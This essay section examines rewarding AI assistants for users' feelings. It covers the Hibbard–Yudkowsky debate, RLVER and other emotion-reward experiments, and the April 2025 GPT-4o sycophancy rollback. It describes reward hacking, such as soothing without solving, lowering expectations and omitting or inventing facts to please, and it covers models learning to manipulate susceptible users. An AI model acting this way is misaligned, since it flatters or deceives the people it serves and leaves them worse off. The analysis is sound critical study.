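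Ford, Phoebe Lam, John and Mauss (2018) studied people who accept unpleasant feelings without judging themselves for having them. In a survey of 1,003 students, the more accepting ones had better psychological health. In a laboratory study, 156 people had to give a speech, and those who were more accepting felt less bad about it. Another 222 people kept diaries for two weeks. The more accepting among them had milder negative feelings on stressful days, and this statistically explained their better psychological health six months later. All three studies compared people who already differed in how accepting they were, so they can't show that learning to accept feelings would produce the same benefits.

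The benefit came from accepting feelings, not situations. The underpaid worker could therefore accept that she is upset without accepting her low pay. Acceptance also seems to make people feel better over time without anyone trying to change the feeling, which counts against an assistant that tries to change it with every reply.

People don't always want to feel good. Maya Tamir, Shalom Schwartz and colleagues (2017) asked 2,324 students in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Most wanted more pleasant emotions and fewer unpleasant ones. But about one in ten wanted to feel more anger or hatred than they did, and about as many wanted to feel less love or empathy. Students whose emotions were close to the ones they wanted were more satisfied with their lives and had fewer symptoms of depression, even when they wanted unpleasant emotions. Tamir gives the example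 of someone who reads about child abuse and thinks she should be angrier about it than she is.

The students answered only once, so being satisfied with life may have made them content with their emotions, rather than the reverse. The unpleasant feelings in the study were also all hostile ones, and Tamir has said that fear, sadness and guilt need separate tests. Some people probably want to feel those too. Someone writing her mother's eulogy may cry over every paragraph and not want to stop, but an assistant designed to make her feel better within ten minutes would suggest doing it another day.

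## What happens when an AI system is trained on people's feelings

The fourth premise of the case for calm is that the other three stay true when a capable system works hard to raise the signal. People debated this more than twenty years ago in response to Bill Hibbard's proposal to reward machines for human happiness.

### Rewarding machines for happy faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) asked how to ensure that machines far more intelligent than people are safe. He proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build these recognisers into more powerful machines as the source of reward, so that these machines learned to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard also wanted the machines to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to learn from those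 predictions. He didn't trust written laws to keep machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and a clever enough machine would find loopholes in them.

Hibbard warned against reducing the objective to average happiness, because the average can rise when someone dies. If three people rate their happiness 8, 7 and 3, their average is 6, but it rises to 7.5 if the unhappiest of them dies. He took a mother's love as his model, since a mother values each child and attends to whichever one needs her.

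Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, saw a more basic problem. In 2003 he told Hibbard that a machine could satisfy this objective with a drug that made everyone euphoric, or by manufacturing enormous numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. The machine would appear to work until it was powerful enough to do either. Hibbard (2003) replied in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, an email to a discussion list, that an intelligent machine would predict the long-term effects of its actions. It would learn that people are happy when they have friends, freedom and worthwhile work, and unhappy when they are lonely or addicted to drugs. For example, he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

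Yudkowsky later asked whether Hibbard's machine might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky replied in the essay *Magical Categories* that any set of labelled photographs fits many ideas of what a smile is, and the machine may not learn the one its makers had in mind. He illustrated this with a story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It worked perfectly on their photographs and no better than chance on the army's. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

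Hibbard was right that recognition would improve. A current language model can easily explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person. But telling two things apart doesn't help if both earn the same reward. A child whose parents pay her for each book she says she has read may skim even though she knows that isn't reading. Yudkowsky similarly argued that even a machine with a perfect idea of a human smile could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Hibbard's example of his wife doesn't settle the matter either, because he already cared about her and not only about the sound of her voice. He needed to show that a machine trained on the sound would come to care about the person.

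By 2008 Hibbard had changed the target from expressions of happiness to "long-term life satisfaction". In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a different mistake. A machine with this objective would get the most reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. After that, he considered the dispute about smiley faces moot.

This error matters more for present-day assistants than the smiley faces do, because it doesn't depend on a bad sensor or on an AI powerful enough to take over the galaxy. Hibbard had replaced momentary feeling with something close to evaluative wellbeing, and the problem remained. An assistant can change how satisfied someone is by changing her life or by changing what she expects from it, and conversation is much better suited to changing expectations.

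### What Hume AI optimised

Hume AI, which measures emotional expression, sold something similar to what Hibbard had described. Its Empathic Voice Interface is a conversational system that listens to a speaker's tone as well as her words. In a press release for the launch, Hume AI described the system's responses as "optimized for user satisfaction over time". On its website, the company also said that the system improved itself by learning from users' reactions, "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". In a later version of the site, it mentioned only user satisfaction, which it said it had optimised through "reinforcement learning for human expression".

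These are advertisements, and neither version of the site explained how the company calculated the reward or whether anyone became happier. A system can also achieve one of the two goals without the other. A caller may be satisfied with a pleasant voice that promises a refund, then unhappy a month later when no refund has come. The company's explanation of its aims is more modest and more plausible. Hume AI quotes its founder, Alan Cowen, as wanting AI to understand what frustrates and confuses a person and to learn their preferences from that. A person's frustration with an assistant is often good evidence that the assistant has done something wrong, but frustration with their employer is not.

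The people who started Hume left before they could test the idea over many years. In January 2026 Cowen and several engineers moved to Google DeepMind as part of a licensing agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Hume AI Names Andrew Ettinger CEO, Expands Partnerships* (2026) reports that Google's licence is not exclusive, so Hume kept its technology. The new chief executive came from a company that supplies training data to AI laboratories, and Hume AI (2026) said he would speed up its growth in research services. The voice interface was still on Hume AI's website in the spring, but by August the site Parse (2026), which tracks how AI systems describe companies, presented Hume mainly as a provider of data and evaluation for other companies' voice systems.

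### Training on a simulated user's mood

The most fully documented attempt to train a language model on feelings comes from the Chinese company Tencent. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, did not use real people. Their "user" was a second language model playing a character with a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user reasoned about how the reply had made it feel, changed its emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, and wrote an answer. The conversation ended when the simulated user had reached its emotional goal, when its score fell to zero or after ten turns. If *e* is the score at the end, the reward for the conversation was

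*r* = *e* / 100

A simulated user that finishes at 80 therefore gives a reward of 0.8, whether it was content throughout or miserable until the last reply. What would have happened to such a person the next day doesn't affect the reward.

The researchers wrote 500 scenarios about topics like academic stress and quarrels, and instructed the model to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters, in several ways, some of which required it to write out its reasoning before each reply. They then tested it on emotional support and on "chit chat" (more ordinary conversation), scoring it in both by the mood of simulated users.

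| Model | Emotional support | Chit chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| After training, without written reasoning | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| After training, with written reasoning | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The trained model overtook o3 at emotional support and nearly matched Gemini, though both are far larger. Its score on a set of maths problems fell only from 77.8 to 76.6, so the training hadn't ruined its other abilities. But in ordinary conversation it remained about 21 points behind both. It seems to have learned partly how to please this kind of simulated user in this kind of scenario. The emotional support test also used the same underlying simulator as the training, so a high score there isn't fully independent evidence of skill.

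The model's replies became more empathetic with training. Another language model sorted them by strategy. In the best version, deep empathy became more than eight times as frequent and praise also increased, while advice and analysis of the problem stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (solution-oriented) to +5 (empathetic), all the versions began on the solution side, and the best one reached 4.08. Wang and colleagues describe this as progress from "shallow solutions to genuine empathy", and they call advice a low-effort shortcut that the reward kept the model from exploiting.

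That description suits someone who mainly wants a friend to listen. Advice often comes too early, and before training it lowered the simulated users' scores by 4 points on average. In the best version, the advice that remained raised their scores, so the model had probably learned something about when to offer it. But someone whose employer owes her money wants advice, and a model that has learned to withhold it is a worse assistant for her.

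Models that didn't write out their reasoning tended to offer stock reassurance, such as "I'm here for you". Such phrases suit almost any sad person and rarely anger them, so a model can safely earn a moderate reward without understanding the person's problem. However, a language model acting as judge gave one of these models the highest mark for practical suggestions, so the shift towards reassurance wasn't complete.

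Wang and colleagues checked for reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers didn't intend, by testing whether the model was merely writing longer replies. They found that it wasn't. They also argue that their scores are "verifiable", since each change follows from written reasoning about the character. But checking that reasoning shows only why the simulator gave the score, not whether a person would have felt better. The simulator's scores correlate strongly with established questionnaires about relationships, but researchers found that correlation when they were using the scores to test models. Training a model to raise the scores could weaken it.

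The researchers also built a simulated user that was harder to please. It accepted the model's approach 33 percent of the time, versus 52 percent for the ordinary one, and revealed less about its feelings. Training on it produced a worse model, even when tested with difficult users. Among models that wrote out their reasoning, the one trained on difficult users scored 44.7 on that test, and the one trained on ordinary users scored 59.6. Perhaps the difficult users gave too little positive feedback for a small model to learn from. A developer who wants training to go smoothly therefore has a reason to choose simulated users who are easy to comfort.

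### When the user also has something to get done

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, worked on assistants that find and book things for people, so they could measure whether the user got what she wanted as well as how she felt. Their reward, the "emotion advantage", compares several possible replies to the same message. A simulated user reacts to each one, and the reaction counts as *m* = 1 if it is positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. The reward is

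*r* = (*m* − average of *m*) / standard deviation of *m*

If three of four replies would annoy the user (−1 each) and the fourth would leave her neutral (0), the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The fourth reply gets a reward of (0 + 0.75) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and the others get about −0.6 each. This is fairer to the assistant than rewarding the user's mood, because someone may arrive in a terrible mood for unrelated reasons.

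The researchers trained versions of the same system with different rewards and ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each. The errors in the table are facts that the assistant left out of its reply or made up.

| Reward used in training | User sentiment (−1 to 1) | Tasks completed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only imitation of human examples | 0.342 | 54.7% | 1.50% |
| Emotion only | 0.404 | 49.0% | 2.19% |
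| Task completion only | 0.339 | 56.9% | 1.89% |
| Both | 0.352 | 58.0% | 1.71% |

Training on emotion alone produced the happiest simulated users and the fewest completed bookings. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the user even when it omits or invents information. For example, a user told that her hotel has free parking will be pleased until she arrives and finds none.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different, initially weaker language model, however, training on emotion alone raised completion from 47.5 to 49.8 percent, though errors also rose. They think different models exploit the same reward in different ways, so a developer can't assume that a reward that was harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

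Combining the rewards worked best for task completion in both models. Ninety-nine people rated their mood after using the combined system at 4.22 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.05 for a version without emotional training. The combined system also asked clarifying questions in 73 percent of conversations, up from 53 percent. This is good evidence that attention to feelings can improve an assistant when the reward also depends on completing the task. However, a booking is unusually easy to check, and there is no equally simple test of whether someone handled a dispute with her manager well.

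### Real reactions

Simulated users may not behave like people, so Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They treated what a person wrote next as evidence of how good the previous reply had been. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent were neutral and gave no clear evidence, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. From the messages that did carry a signal, including follow-up questions that suggested interest, the researchers assembled 186,000 examples and trained a reward model, which predicts users' reactions and can score new replies during training.

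It did well, particularly at preferring correct answers to ones that were only long or well presented. A chatbot that Peng and colleagues trained with it improved from 83.6 to 87.9 percent on a set of school maths problems. People who ask for a calculation or a piece of code often notice when it is wrong and complain, so their displeasure gives information about quality.

Users' displeasure was misleading when the chatbot had correctly refused a harmful request, because it in effect marked a good reply as bad. The researchers looked for such cases and corrected the labels, finding only about 572, or 0.3 percent of the data. When they trained a smaller version of the reward model without the corrections, it learned to treat refusing as wrong, and its accuracy on requests that the chatbot ought to refuse fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent.

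Both results make sense if people's reactions are a good guide to what they can check immediately. A user can tell right away that a program doesn't run, but she can't yet tell whether an assistant was right to say that her complaint has no legal basis or to tell her something she didn't want to hear.

Other researchers hope to read people's reactions from the brain instead of from their messages. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people with a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the head to track blood flow. The participants watched or controlled a robot arm or a simple video game, and software used the recordings to estimate how well the robot or game character was doing. On a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 100 percent is perfect, the software scored 67 percent at separating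 good performance from poor and 46 percent at distinguishing three levels. Nobody has yet trained a system on these recordings. The researchers can check the brain signal against whether the spacecraft in the game crashed, an advantage that a calm reward lacks.

### How a score can rise without doing any good

Training strengthens whatever behavior has tended to come before a high reward. Because a score for calm can rise in several ways that leave a person no better off, these systems can learn to produce misleading scores without planning to deceive anyone.

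The assistant can change the reading without changing how the user feels. Slow breathing makes the gaps between heartbeats more uneven, so a user who takes ten slow breaths just before the watch measures her will look calmer even if she is still angry. At the same level of reported stress, the Dutch students' Garmin stress scores were higher at midday than in the morning, so an assistant could also get better readings by putting off difficult subjects until the morning. Voice software already seems to pick up similar quirks in its tests. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* reports that several models reproduced known mistakes in the official transcripts and supplied words that the testers had removed from the recording.

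An assistant rewarded for a slow pulse can also change the body. A beta blocker slows the heart whether or not anything in the person's life has improved. Regular running also lowers the resting pulse and is good for most people, but the assistant would have no incentive to recommend it over the drug.

An assistant can soothe someone without solving her problem, and a better sensor would not prevent this, because the reading is accurate and she does feel calmer. But she has lost the time or motivation to deal with what was upsetting her. Reassurance keeps obsessive-compulsive disorder going in the same way.

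Over months, an assistant might lower a person's expectations. It could tell a worker that most people dislike their jobs, that managers are under pressure too, and that she is lucky to have work. Each remark is reasonable and may be true, but if they accumulate, she will be calmer at every reading and less likely to ask for anything. This is Hibbard's 2012 error without any superintelligence. The technique is hard to condemn outright because good friends and therapists also help people let go of impossible standards, though they first ask whether the standards are impossible.

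Finally, the average score can rise when the wrong people leave. Suppose an assistant has 100 users, and half of them are easy to soothe and give an average reward of 0.2 each. The other half have problems that talking doesn't fix and give −0.1. The overall average is 0.05. If half of the second group give up on the assistant, the average becomes

(50 × 0.2 − 25 × 0.1) / 75 = 0.1

The score has doubled, although nobody is calmer and 25 people with serious problems have lost whatever help they were getting. Hibbard worried that a machine might raise average happiness by letting unhappy people die. A company's average can rise for the same statistical reason when unhappy users cancel their subscriptions.

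### What a high score predicts

Even an assistant that does none of these things will disappoint a developer who takes its highest scores at face value. Let *V* be how much good a reply does and *P* the score it receives. Suppose the score equals the value plus some noise *N* that has nothing to do with the value:

*P* = *V* + *N*

Measure all three from their averages, so that each has a mean of zero. If value and noise both follow bell curves, the expected value of a reply that scored *p* is

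E[*V* | *P* = *p*] = *p* · var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*N*))

where var, the variance, measures how widely something is spread. With a variance of 1 for the value and 3 for the noise, the fraction is 1/4, so a reply with a score of 4 has an expected value of only 1. The rest is luck. A reply gets an exceptional score partly by being good and partly by catching the person as she was sitting down with a cup of tea, and picking the top scores picks out both.

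If a better sensor cuts the variance of the noise from 3 to 1, the same score of 4 predicts a value of 2. But if only the Dutch students' feelings mattered, the fraction for their Garmin scores would be about one thousandth.

Under the formula, a higher score always predicts a higher value, so chasing the score does some good, though less than the score suggests. This depends on the noise being independent of value and having no extreme cases. Suppose instead that the sensor ranks 999 of every 1,000 replies perfectly but gives the top score to the remaining one, which is worthless. A system writes a number of replies at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If the value of the other replies follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the results are as follows.

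| Replies to choose from | Chance that at least one fools the sensor | Average value of the reply it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | about 0 |

Searching through more replies helps at first, but eventually all of the gains are lost. A developer who tested the system with 100 replies would correctly conclude that the score was an excellent guide, and would have no warning of what happens with 10,000. This is the weakness in the fourth premise, because evidence from ordinary life corresponds to the top of the table, where the searches are smallest.

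### Three replies to the underpaid worker

It is also too optimistic to assume that noise is independent of value when what calms a person also harms her. Suppose the worker with the old payslips is owed $3,000 by her employer, and a claim would have a 60 percent chance of succeeding. The reward is again the proportional change in her heart rate variability from its usual 40 milliseconds. The figures are invented, but their order is plausible.

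| Reply | Heart rate variability | Calm reward tonight | Chance that she claims within three months | Average back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It was probably an honest mistake, so breathe slowly and sleep on it | 46 ms | 0.15 | 10% | $180 |
| B. Breathe slowly for five minutes, then add up the shortfall and draft a claim | 42 ms | 0.05 | 70% | $1,260 |
| C. Add up the shortfall and draft a claim straight away | 34 ms | −0.15 | 60% | $1,080 |

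Reply A is best for calm tonight but by far the worst after three months. Reply B beats Reply C on both measures, so the two rankings aren't exact opposites. A little calm helps her get through the paperwork, so rewarding calm trains the system to begin the conversation well but end it badly.

Training turns these scores into habits. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from how the model behaved originally. With the ideal result of such training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

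old probability × e^(*r*/*β*)

where e is about 2.718 and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. A small *β* means a weak penalty, so the reward has more influence. Suppose the assistant initially gives reply A 10 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 60 percent.

| Training | A | B | C | Average calm reward | Average back pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 60% | −0.06 | $1,044 |
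| Light (*β* = 0.3) | 19% | 40% | 41% | −0.01 | $984 |
| Heavy (*β* = 0.05) | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.12 | $498 |

Heavy training raises the average reward from negative to well above zero, but it costs the average worker more than half of her back pay. The developer's dashboard shows only the reward, so the training looks like a success.

### Would lighter training or a better measure be enough?

The light version costs her only $60, which supports the common reply to such worries that nobody has to maximise calm. A developer could train gently, stop early and keep most of the original model's judgement, and the assistant would be somewhat kinder and hardly less useful.

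Experiments by Micah Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is less safe than it sounds. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models could learn to manipulate or deceive people to get approval. When only a small minority of users responded well to manipulation or deception, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. Filtering the training data and adding safety examples helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler. Because the users were simulated and the feedback was approval rather than heartbeat measurements, the results don't establish how often real assistants would do this, but they show that a small average change can hide a large change for a few people. In the worker's case, an average loss of $60 might mean that everyone loses $60, or that one worker in fifty loses the whole $3,000.

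A developer who trains lightly also has to know when to stop, and she can't judge that from the reward, which was still rising when the back pay had halved. Someone has to follow a sample of users for three months and find out what happened to them. A developer willing to do that has a measure of what she cares about and might as well use it in training.

The more promising answer is to use better proxies. Feng and colleagues found that feelings made a useful reward once task completion counted as well. The same approach works on the three replies to the worker. If the assistant gets 1 point whenever the user sends a claim, on top of its calm reward, the expected rewards are 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.45 for C, so B, the best reply for her, now earns the most. Calm still matters, because it contributes to B's lead over C.

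But a count of claims is also a proxy. An assistant rewarded for each claim would soon draft claims for people whose employers had paid them correctly, and some of those people would needlessly damage their relationship with a decent manager. A developer could reward successful claims instead, but each result would take months. The assistant might then earn the most reward by discouraging anyone with a difficult case, including people who were owed a lot of money.

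## Whether people who feel better after talking to an assistant are better off

The figures for the underpaid worker were invented, but several research teams have followed real people for weeks after they talked to an assistant. The teams changed how the assistant talked, or what people talked to it about, and compared how people felt right after a conversation with how they were doing later. None of the teams trained a model on heart data.

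### Straight after a conversation, and weeks later

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth discussed hobbies. Everyone answered wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

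In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of the Llama model, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. They made them with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction, in this case toward building a relationship with the user. They randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to a version and to a topic, either their own emotional life or government policy. People talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

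In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, in which an assistant agrees with or praises its user without justification. In their longest experiment, 1,364 Americans either used no AI or had twelve conversations over three weeks with GPT-4o, set up to agree with them, stay neutral or challenge them. The conversations were about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

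| Trial | What the researchers compared | Straight after a conversation | Later, or over the whole trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice on a problem with a chat about hobbies | Wellbeing score 0.09 lower after advice | No clear difference (0.02 lower) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly versions with cold ones | Feelings 2.5 points out of 100 more pleasant with friendly versions | No difference in emotional or social health |
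| Ibrahim and colleagues | An agreeing assistant with a neutral one | People felt better after talking to the agreeing one | No difference in affect; slightly lower satisfaction with human company |

In all three trials, the kind of conversation that felt better at the time left people no better off later. If a developer had rewarded GPT-4o for how good people felt at the end of the 20 minutes, training would have favoured asking people about their hobbies over helping them with their problems.

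The trial by Kirk and colleagues found no lasting benefit from friendliness, and a shortage of participants doesn't fully explain that result. For emotional health, the plausible effect ranged from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better. Even at the top of that range, the average person with a friendly version would be doing better than only about 52 percent of those with a cold one.

But these trials compare one kind of conversation with another, so they can't show that talking to an assistant does nothing. Luettgau and colleagues had no group that went without AI, and few people would expect a single chat to improve someone's wellbeing three weeks later. Their questionnaires could also have missed practical results, such as a medical appointment that someone would otherwise have put off.

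About three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said at follow-up that they had followed the assistant's advice, as did 62 percent of those with the most severe problems. Those who followed it reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. People who act on suggestions may simply have been readier to change something. Either way, an assistant whose advice people follow this often can do good or harm that doesn't show in their mood.

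### Enjoying it less and missing it more

The pleasure of a friendly assistant also faded. In the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the friendly versions slightly less engaging than at first and the cold ones more engaging.

Meanwhile, people became sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a distinction from research on addiction. About 23 percent of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. When the friendly version also discussed people's emotional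 lives, the estimate was one more person for every 11.

The sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the assistant. People typically miss a good friend too, even after the novelty has worn off. But friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas these participants felt less understood as the month went on. A developer who measured only how people felt after each conversation would see that they were enjoying it less and might make the assistant friendlier, which could strengthen the attachment without improving anyone's health.

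People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the assistant only once. The people who discussed their emotions were doing about as well as this group, and those who debated policy were doing better. This suggests that the people who discussed their emotions more likely missed a benefit than were harmed, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies, and it isn't clear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

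### Being told you are right

An assistant can make one person feel better while harming another. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 posts in which people described a quarrel and asked an internet forum whether they had behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community judged that they had. On average, responses from eleven leading language models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 percent of these cases.

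The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a critical model. After eight rounds of messages, those with the sycophantic model were about one point more convinced on a seven-point scale that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's replies as better and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50 percent after sycophantic ones.

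These experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, measured everything straight after the exchange. The "dependence" in the title therefore means wanting to use the model again, and the researchers didn't check whether participants later apologised. The critical model's replies also expressed disapproval of what people had done, so some of the gap may come from that disapproval rather than the other model's flattery. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people tended to read them as agreement.

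Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral version by having a second model remove any affirming language. Compared with this version, a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This supports the suspicion about disapproval, though blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right.

Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant left people less satisfied with their real-life social contact. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral assistant, though they spent just as much time with others. The researchers' analysis suggests that people were less satisfied because the assistant now seemed to understand them nearly as well as their friends and family did. The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. A user would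 also find this kind of harm hard to notice, since each conversation went well and her friends hadn't changed.

Users may not protect themselves by choosing a franker assistant. When 500 people tried all three styles unlabeled, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. Myra Cheng, who led the earlier experiments, told Stanford University (2026) that AI makes it easy to avoid friction with other people, and that this friction can be productive in healthy relationships.

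### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened in a product with 500 million weekly users. The company trains ChatGPT's models on a mixture of rewards that cover, for instance, whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. For an update to GPT-4o, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after a reply. It had reason to think this would help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

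The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, two days later, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. These changes included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations. OpenAI hasn't published data showing how much the ratings contributed.

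OpenAI had several chances during testing to stop the launch. The model did well on the standard tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial relied on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which replies they preferred, and how much they used the product. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on such a test whether or not it is good for them.

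In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret. But Hibbard adopted the same target and later criticized it, because a system can raise satisfaction by lowering people's expectations.

### Approval is not the same as feeling good

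The GPT-4o episode is the best-known case in which training on users' immediate reactions went wrong, but a thumbs-up records what a user thought of a reply rather than how the user felt.

How people feel after a conversation and how helpful they find it can both be measured within minutes, and both tend to rise when the assistant agrees with them. People who talked to the sycophantic assistant for three weeks felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful.

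How long someone has used an assistant can also affect how they rate it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Their ratings of its competence, usefulness and closeness to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them.

People can approve of a reply that makes them feel worse, such as one that points out a serious mistake in their tax return. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the friendly versions more likeable and engaging but no more helpful, and their ratings of helpfulness didn't decline in the same way as their enjoyment. So asking "Was this helpful?" may be somewhat safer than asking "Did you enjoy this?" or measuring mood.

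People can also approve of replies that agitate them. Someone furious with her sister may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the sister a monster, even as her heart beats faster. A reward for calm would have penalised that reply, so its defenders could fairly say that it would have prevented some of what went wrong in April 2025. However, the same reward would favour telling her that she did nothing wrong and can stop thinking about it. That reply is also sycophantic if she started the quarrel, and it makes an apology just as unlikely.

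### When assistants do help

The strongest evidence of lasting benefit comes from a system built for treatment. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* describes a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list. The app prompted users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

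Symptoms of all three kinds of problem fell more among Therabot's users than among people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among users with depression, and that users trusted the chatbot about as much as people trust a mental health professional.

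The 51 percent improvement compares users with themselves at the start of the trial. People on waiting lists often improve too, so the figure overstates Therabot's effect. Comparing users with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of daily attention or hope. Because users kept the app during the follow-up, the trial doesn't show whether the gains last without it.

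Even so, this is a real benefit, and symptoms measured over weeks are a better standard than mood at the end of a chat. The result shows that an assistant can leave people better off, which the trials of general-purpose models might lead one to doubt. But it doesn't support rewarding an assistant for users' momentary feelings. Therabot's makers designed it to use established treatment techniques, and they contrast it with companion chatbots, which can be highly engaging but haven't been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms.

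*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot, both on the day and over a week. Talking to the chatbot reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. But in another experiment in the review, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though the people texting each other had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage. The review also cites a six-week study in which students with a companion app designed for wellness improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without it.

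Longer use of ordinary chatbots gives less reason for optimism. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for how lonely they had been at the start. But people chose how long to talk, so those having a bad month may have used the chatbot more.

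Taking the assistant away settles which causes which. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for only one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, saw more people in person, and spent no less time working. Two weeks after the ban ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

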